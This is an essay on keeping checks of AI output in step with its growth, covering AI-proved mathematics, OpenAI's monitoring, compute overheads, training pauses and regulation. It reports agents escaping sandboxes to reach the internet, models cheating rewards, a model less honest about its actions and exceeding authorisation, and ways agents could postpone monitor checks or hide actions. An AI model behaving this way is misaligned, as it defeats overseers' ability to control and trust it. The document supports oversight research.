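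In October, OpenAI said that its model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether the equations behind much of particle physics rest on firm mathematical ground. The written proof has 1,147 pages and the Lean version about a million lines. A committee of five outside physicists checked that the Lean version corresponded to the problem, and said on 10 November, two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, that it was satisfied. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the members said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof.

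The physicists could do this partly because experts had long agreed on a precise statement of the problem. Most of OpenAI's results lack such a statement, and several mathematicians suspect that its model came up with some of the questions itself, because they are so specific or contradict what experts believed. Specialists then have to judge both whether the statement is right and whether the result matters.

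A formal proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is correct either. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team compared the two versions of the Navier–Stokes proof and found that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the written argument. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have come up with two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. If so, the theorem holds, but the computer hasn't checked the argument in the paper, which mathematicians would read to learn the method.

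Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show why the theorem is true. Mathematicians read proofs partly to find techniques for other problems, and they disagree about the value of a proof that no person has read in full. In late November, specialists in computer-checked mathematics certified an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports the same disagreement about that proof. Whether the lack of a full human reading counts as a failure of oversight depends on the purpose of the check, and it doesn't for someone who only needs the theorem to be true.

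### The results without a formal proof

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 AI-generated manuscripts on 372 groups of related results. They took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of reasoning by its ChatGPT Pro service. About 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The others depend on human readers, as nearly all mathematics did before. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors.

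The errors came to light within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated a central argument in one paper and a construction used in the other two. It also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting statements among other changes, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Lean would have rejected a step made invalid by a wrong sign, so the withdrawn papers almost certainly had no complete formal proof. Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit by OpenAI, while Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts.

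The withdrawals and revisions together affected 17 manuscripts, or 2.4% of the total. Infobae's account from late November still lists three withdrawals. Like the flat revert rate at the software company, these figures are hard to interpret because they include only errors that somebody found, and few people have read most of the papers. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks that some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about results without a Lean proof.

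Reading the manuscripts is slow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 in his own field, number theory, and found seven notable and only one formally verified. Another mathematician found even the summaries, which fill about 40 pages, overwhelming to read. If the 42% rate of formal proof applies to the 372 groups, about 215 have none. A specialist spending one week on each of these, which may be too little for research of this kind, would need more than four years to check them all. OpenAI's model would produce the same results in about 650 hours of ChatGPT Pro reasoning.

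AI-written proofs can also be harder to check than human ones. Mathematicians judging AI models' proofs for the First Proof project struggled to tell which were correct, because the models made mistakes that no person who understood the terminology would make. Reviewers usually treat fluent use of technical language as a sign of competence, but this sign is unreliable with AI. The team plans to hire anonymous reviewers for its second round, with money from grants and AI companies, but Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* warns that subtly wrong proofs may soon overwhelm the people available to check them.

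An ordinary AI model is a poor replacement for expert checkers. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes asking ChatGPT, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, about one of the most prominent results. It called the result "a serious hallucination". That may be correct, or the model may have failed to follow the work of a stronger one. Without a formal proof, only an expert can find out.

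Random sampling could help estimate the overall error rate. If specialists checked 59 randomly chosen unformalised results and found them all correct, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the unformalised results are wrong. Buzzard's 30 can't be used this way because he chose them by subject. But a mathematician who wants to build on one theorem needs to know whether that theorem is correct. Even a single wrong sign can invalidate a result, as it did in three papers that OpenAI withdrew.

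### Where people can keep up

The work of checking written proofs grows with their length, but for formal proofs people need to check only the statements, which are short. If models state ten times as many theorems, specialists still have ten times as many statements to read. They can postpone most of this reading because a false theorem does little harm until someone uses it, whereas an agent's action in a customer's database takes effect at once.

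People can therefore keep up when a program can check a long output against a short, exact description of the right result. This works for some software. A developer can state precisely that a function must return a list in ascending order, and tests or a formal proof can check every version an agent writes. Most AI output can't be checked this way, because nobody has an exact definition of, for example, a fair answer to a customer's complaint or a sensible research plan. The AI tools that reviewed 84% of pull requests at He and colleagues' company were models that could be wrong about the code, not proof checkers.

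## How can checking be kept in step with output?

When no program can prove an output correct, the share of output that gets checked depends on how much a company checks and how much it lets its AI systems produce. The company can make checking grow with output, or hold output back until checking catches up. Governments and outside evaluators can press it to do either.

### Tying checks to output

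A company could reserve a fixed part of its computing power, *m*, for monitoring and use the rest to produce output. If checking an output takes *r* times as much compute as producing it, the share the company can check is

*s* = *m* / (*r* × (1 − *m*)), up to 100%

The amount of output doesn't appear in the formula, so for a given reserve only the cost ratio matters:

| Part of compute reserved for monitoring | Share checked if *r* = 1% | If *r* = 20% | If *r* = 40% |
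|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 100% | 26% | 13% |
| One sixth | 100% | 100% | 50% |

OpenAI reports that its monitoring uses 20% as much compute as the work it checks. At that ratio, reserving a sixth of all compute for monitoring would be enough to check everything. If agents became harder to monitor and the ratio rose to 40%, the same reserve would be enough to check only half of the work.

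No leading developer appears to have promised such a reserve. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* points out that OpenAI's 20% is an estimate of the extra compute that monitoring adds, not a share of its chips, budget or staff that it has set aside. The nearest precedent is OpenAI's promise in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to research on controlling AI much smarter than people. That promise didn't cover monitoring, and "to date" fixed the amount, so if OpenAI's compute had then grown tenfold, the promised share would have fallen to 2%. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the research team never received the promised compute.

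OpenAI now commits to monitoring whole categories of activity, so its monitoring budget has to rise if the cost ratio does. According to Xataka, OpenAI requires monitoring of reinforcement learning and of evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it monitors its most advanced models in "most internal and external deployment settings, including all internal deployments that use tools", so some other deployments may not be monitored.

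Part of OpenAI's checking also grows with output by design. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the company sends a random 5% of the activity that passes its cheap first check to a stronger AI reviewer. This sample can show how much harmful activity the first check misses. Suppose the first check passes a million items, 100 of them harmful, and the reviewer catches 80% of the harmful items it sees. The reviewer reads 50,000 items, about five of them harmful, and flags about four. Dividing four by 0.05 and then by 0.8 gives an estimate of 100 harmful items missed by the first check.

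Reinforcement learning runs and the internal traffic of Codex skip the first check and go straight to the reviewer, which reads them at the end of each turn and whenever an agent condenses its record to make room for more work. OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart. The earlier monitor ran only when an agent handed control back to its user, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*, so an agent could have postponed its check indefinitely by continuing to work. With a time limit, the number of checks grows with the hours agents work, so an agent can't avoid them by working longer.

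*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes OpenAI's Control Room, announced on 9 November, which is the nearest thing to a rule that no agent runs unlogged. Every research job that runs agents must have a link to an approved *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that the work is acceptably safe. The job receives an identification number, which it sends with every request for model output. The software that runs the model then checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If a monitoring system calls for a job to stop, Control Room blocks its model output within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, no research job gets any model output.

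Control Room enforces the rule where the model runs, so researchers can't forget to add it to their programs. It also gives OpenAI a reliable count of the agent jobs in its research systems, which companies often lack, so it can measure what share it checked. At Anthropic, nobody was logging the employee whose agents deleted other people's jobs. Anthropic wrote in August that it was building controls to keep staff from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. But registering a job is not the same as examining what it does, and Control Room doesn't cover customer traffic, which OpenAI serves through separate systems. Another drawback is that one faulty service can halt all research that needs a model.

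Another OpenAI rule ties output to human checking. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company halts a flagged process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Suppose ten people each need 20 minutes per alert, so they can handle 30 an hour. If output doubles and alerts rise from 30 to 60 an hour, about half of the flagged processes will stop. Output therefore slows when checking falls behind, the opposite of what happened with code review. Under this pressure, reviewers may also dismiss alerts too quickly, so the rule works only if somebody checks a sample of the dismissals.

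### Holding output back

A company that can make *E* checks and wants to check at least a share *s*\* of its output has to keep output at or below *E* / *s*\*. In practice, companies have paused particular activities rather than set such a limit.

If a pause only gives checks time to grow, its benefit doesn't last long. In the earlier example, output doubled every four months and checks every six. If the company holds output level for a month while checks keep growing, the share checked rises by about 12%. Once output starts growing again at its old rate, the share falls back to where it was in two months. By the same arithmetic, the gain from an 11-day pause disappears in about three weeks. A pause has a lasting effect only if the company uses it to change how it checks.

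In spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, faster than its systems could vet them. A person had to decide about each environment that the automated review flagged, and faults began to appear faster than staff could fix them. The environments aren't AI output in the sense used so far, but the imbalance is the same. In April, as Anthropic explained on 31 August, it froze all changes to the environments it was using for training. The freeze lasted roughly a month, and Anthropic rebuilt the review process and required each repaired environment to pass review again. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could win by cheating.

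Even after the freeze, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, and some flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic suspects that remaining flaws of this kind contributed to the July break-ins. To test this, it trained a model on 80 real environments that models had cheated in or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, which Anthropic's released models didn't do to the same degree. This is decent evidence that the checks were worth a month's delay, though the experiment used a much higher concentration of bad environments than ordinary training would.

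Anthropic paused training again that summer, this time in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments. By 31 August most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk environments were waiting for an updated classifier, and others were to stay paused until staff could review them by hand.

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on GPT-6 Astra for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In September it suspended training, evaluation and tool-enabled internal use of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use resumed on 1 October. The summer and September pauses at both companies followed incidents in which agents reached the internet or other organisations'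 computers from test or training environments.

OpenAI used the September pause mostly to improve containment. It had teams of AI agents attack its research systems, and they found previously unknown flaws that let the agents escape their test environments and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitor flagged the September breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, so checking wasn't the main bottleneck. The pause is therefore weaker evidence than Anthropic's April freeze that a company will limit its output to what it can check.

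OpenAI's monitoring changed a great deal after July, when it didn't yet cover reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI replayed the record of the July break-in at Hugging Face through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face. A replay is an easier test than a new incident, because OpenAI already knew what the agents had done.

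Some delays affect releases instead of training. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more willing to go beyond what users had authorised. On 18 November, OpenAI still listed the model as held back. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks and says the decision was independent of any security incident.

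On 28 September, during its second pause, OpenAI proposed making such decisions routine. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that "structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". It treats full safety cases, like those in aviation or nuclear power, as an ideal to work towards. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026) lists the main provisions. Monitoring must catch a high proportion of known kinds of misbehaviour, and an unanswered priority alert pauses the run automatically. A staff member from another team writes a dissent looking for flaws in the argument. Any senior leader reviewing the case can veto the run.

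The guidelines set a standard for the catch rate but give no figure for the share checked. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they also cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model by staff or customers. Even so, within about six weeks Control Room made part of the proposal a condition for running research jobs. OpenAI says its new requirements slow its releases.

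### What outsiders require

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring people to check a set share of AI output, but only for a small category. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can effectively oversee them, interpret their output and stop them. It doesn't specify how much of the output people must check, except for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. There, at least two competent people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it, which in effect means checking all such matches twice. Governments can waive this rule in policing and border control where they judge it disproportionate.

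Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform after sale, in proportion to the risk. Providers can meet this requirement by checking a sample. The Act also requires these systems to record events automatically. Neither duty requires providers to publish the share of output they check. The duties don't apply yet, because a 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review (July 2026).

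Most chatbots and coding agents fall outside the high-risk category. Separate duties apply to the most capable general-purpose models, whose developers must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company interprets these duties and similar ones in California. OpenAI applies its process for meeting them to released models, but only "in some cases" to models it uses internally, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. Much of the agent activity that companies now monitor most closely is internal.

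Illinois's SB 315 will bring annual audits from 2028. Audits can make a company's statements more reliable, but an auditor needs a statement to test. If a company promises to monitor its agents "appropriately", the auditor can confirm that a monitor exists, but if it promises to read 25% of tool calls, the auditor can count how many it read. The audit therefore reveals the share of tool calls read only where the company or a regulator has first set a figure.

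The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 is voluntary and not enforceable in court. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026). These commitments address who oversees a company's AI but not how much of its output the overseers should see.

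*Embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside a company with access to its systems, have done more than any of these rules to reveal the share that is checked. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to them in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. A first trial of the arrangement took place in the summer of 2026, when METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring. One of the test's main aims was to estimate the fraction of agent activity that OpenAI monitors (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*).

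The evaluators estimated that 75% to 94% of agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring before 21 July, and 99.2% of internal Codex traffic. Not all of the eligible traffic was checked. A known gap of about 10% in the Codex traffic lowers the share checked to about 89%. An outsider who had seen only OpenAI's design documents would probably have put that share at 99.2%. The evaluators also found a method by which agents could have hidden hundreds of actions from the monitor.

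The arrangement gives OpenAI a good deal of control over what the public learns. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive details, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. The evaluators haven't verified OpenAI's repairs. Companies also worry that embedded staff could take their secrets to rivals. The pilot led to the publication of a share, but the promise to host evaluators doesn't guarantee that the next one will.

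### Could a company meet a required share with worthless checks?

If regulators required companies to check all agent activity, a company could run a tiny classifier that misses nearly all harm and truthfully report that it checks 100%. Checking could fall behind even if every company acts in good faith, because agents may become harder to check. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how much models can reason without writing it down and how well they can control what they write. Better basic training and some design changes improved models' ability to reason without writing it down, while reinforcement learning and training on AI-written data could increase their control over what they write. The researchers call these abilities imperfect indicators, but expect that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning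 as they grow more capable.

A requirement can allow for this by being based on results, such as those of the staged attacks that GovAI proposes, instead of on activity. If evaluators plant the attacks at random in a company's traffic, the monitor will skip some of them, so the number that reach a human reviewer depends on both the share of traffic checked and the monitor's catch rate. If 36 of 100 planted cases reached a reviewer, the effective coverage would be about 36%, give or take nine percentage points. The evaluators would have to choose the cases, since a company could pick easy ones. The test would still cover only the kinds of attack they had thought of, and an agent might find others.

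According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass an agreed level of ability. At the first level, the main test would be how well people can monitor the model. The levels would be set partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next words of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

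A company that must check a required share of its output may also pick the unit that makes it look best, such as chat replies instead of agents' tool calls. A regulator can prevent this by naming the unit. The pilot at OpenAI suggests a workable unit for agents, since it measured the share of *inference*, the computing that models use to produce output, which companies already have to meter. The amount of computing an action uses is a poor guide to how dangerous it is, so a sensible rule would set a separate share for actions that nobody can undo. A single percentage would be worse than none if it led a company to spread its checks evenly instead of checking the riskiest output more closely.

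### What slowing down costs when rivals don't

OpenAI says its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that in August Anthropic had seen no need to pause, although it did pause its higher-risk training environments that month.

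The cost of checking is easier to estimate than the cost of a pause. At a cost ratio of 20%, a rival with the same chips and no checks produces 1.2 times as much as a company that checks everything. If output doubles every five and a half months, as traffic through Google's model APIs did, growing by a factor of 1.2 takes

5.5 × log₂ 1.2 ≈ 1.4 months

Checking everything therefore leaves the company about six weeks behind the rival, and the gap stays at six weeks as long as the cost ratio doesn't change. That could matter a lot to a company racing to release a model first, but it's far smaller than the gap a year-long halt would create. The estimate leaves out the benefits of checking. OpenAI has had to inform more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents, and it has also lost time to its pauses.

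Common rules would remove the disadvantage, because they would apply to every company. Altman and Brockman make this argument for shared standards, and Anthropic has said the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate the pace of AI development. Companies can also slow down conditionally. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi suggests that Anthropic answer OpenAI's decision by releasing no new top model until the end of the year, unless OpenAI releases an upgrade or a rival catches up. Anthropic would give up little, because it could respond as soon as it lost its lead. Outsiders can see whether a company releases a model, but extra training and unmonitored internal use are much harder to detect, so similar promises about those would need inspectors.

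Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. Developers that don't join could still run their agents unchecked and use the compute they save to produce more output.
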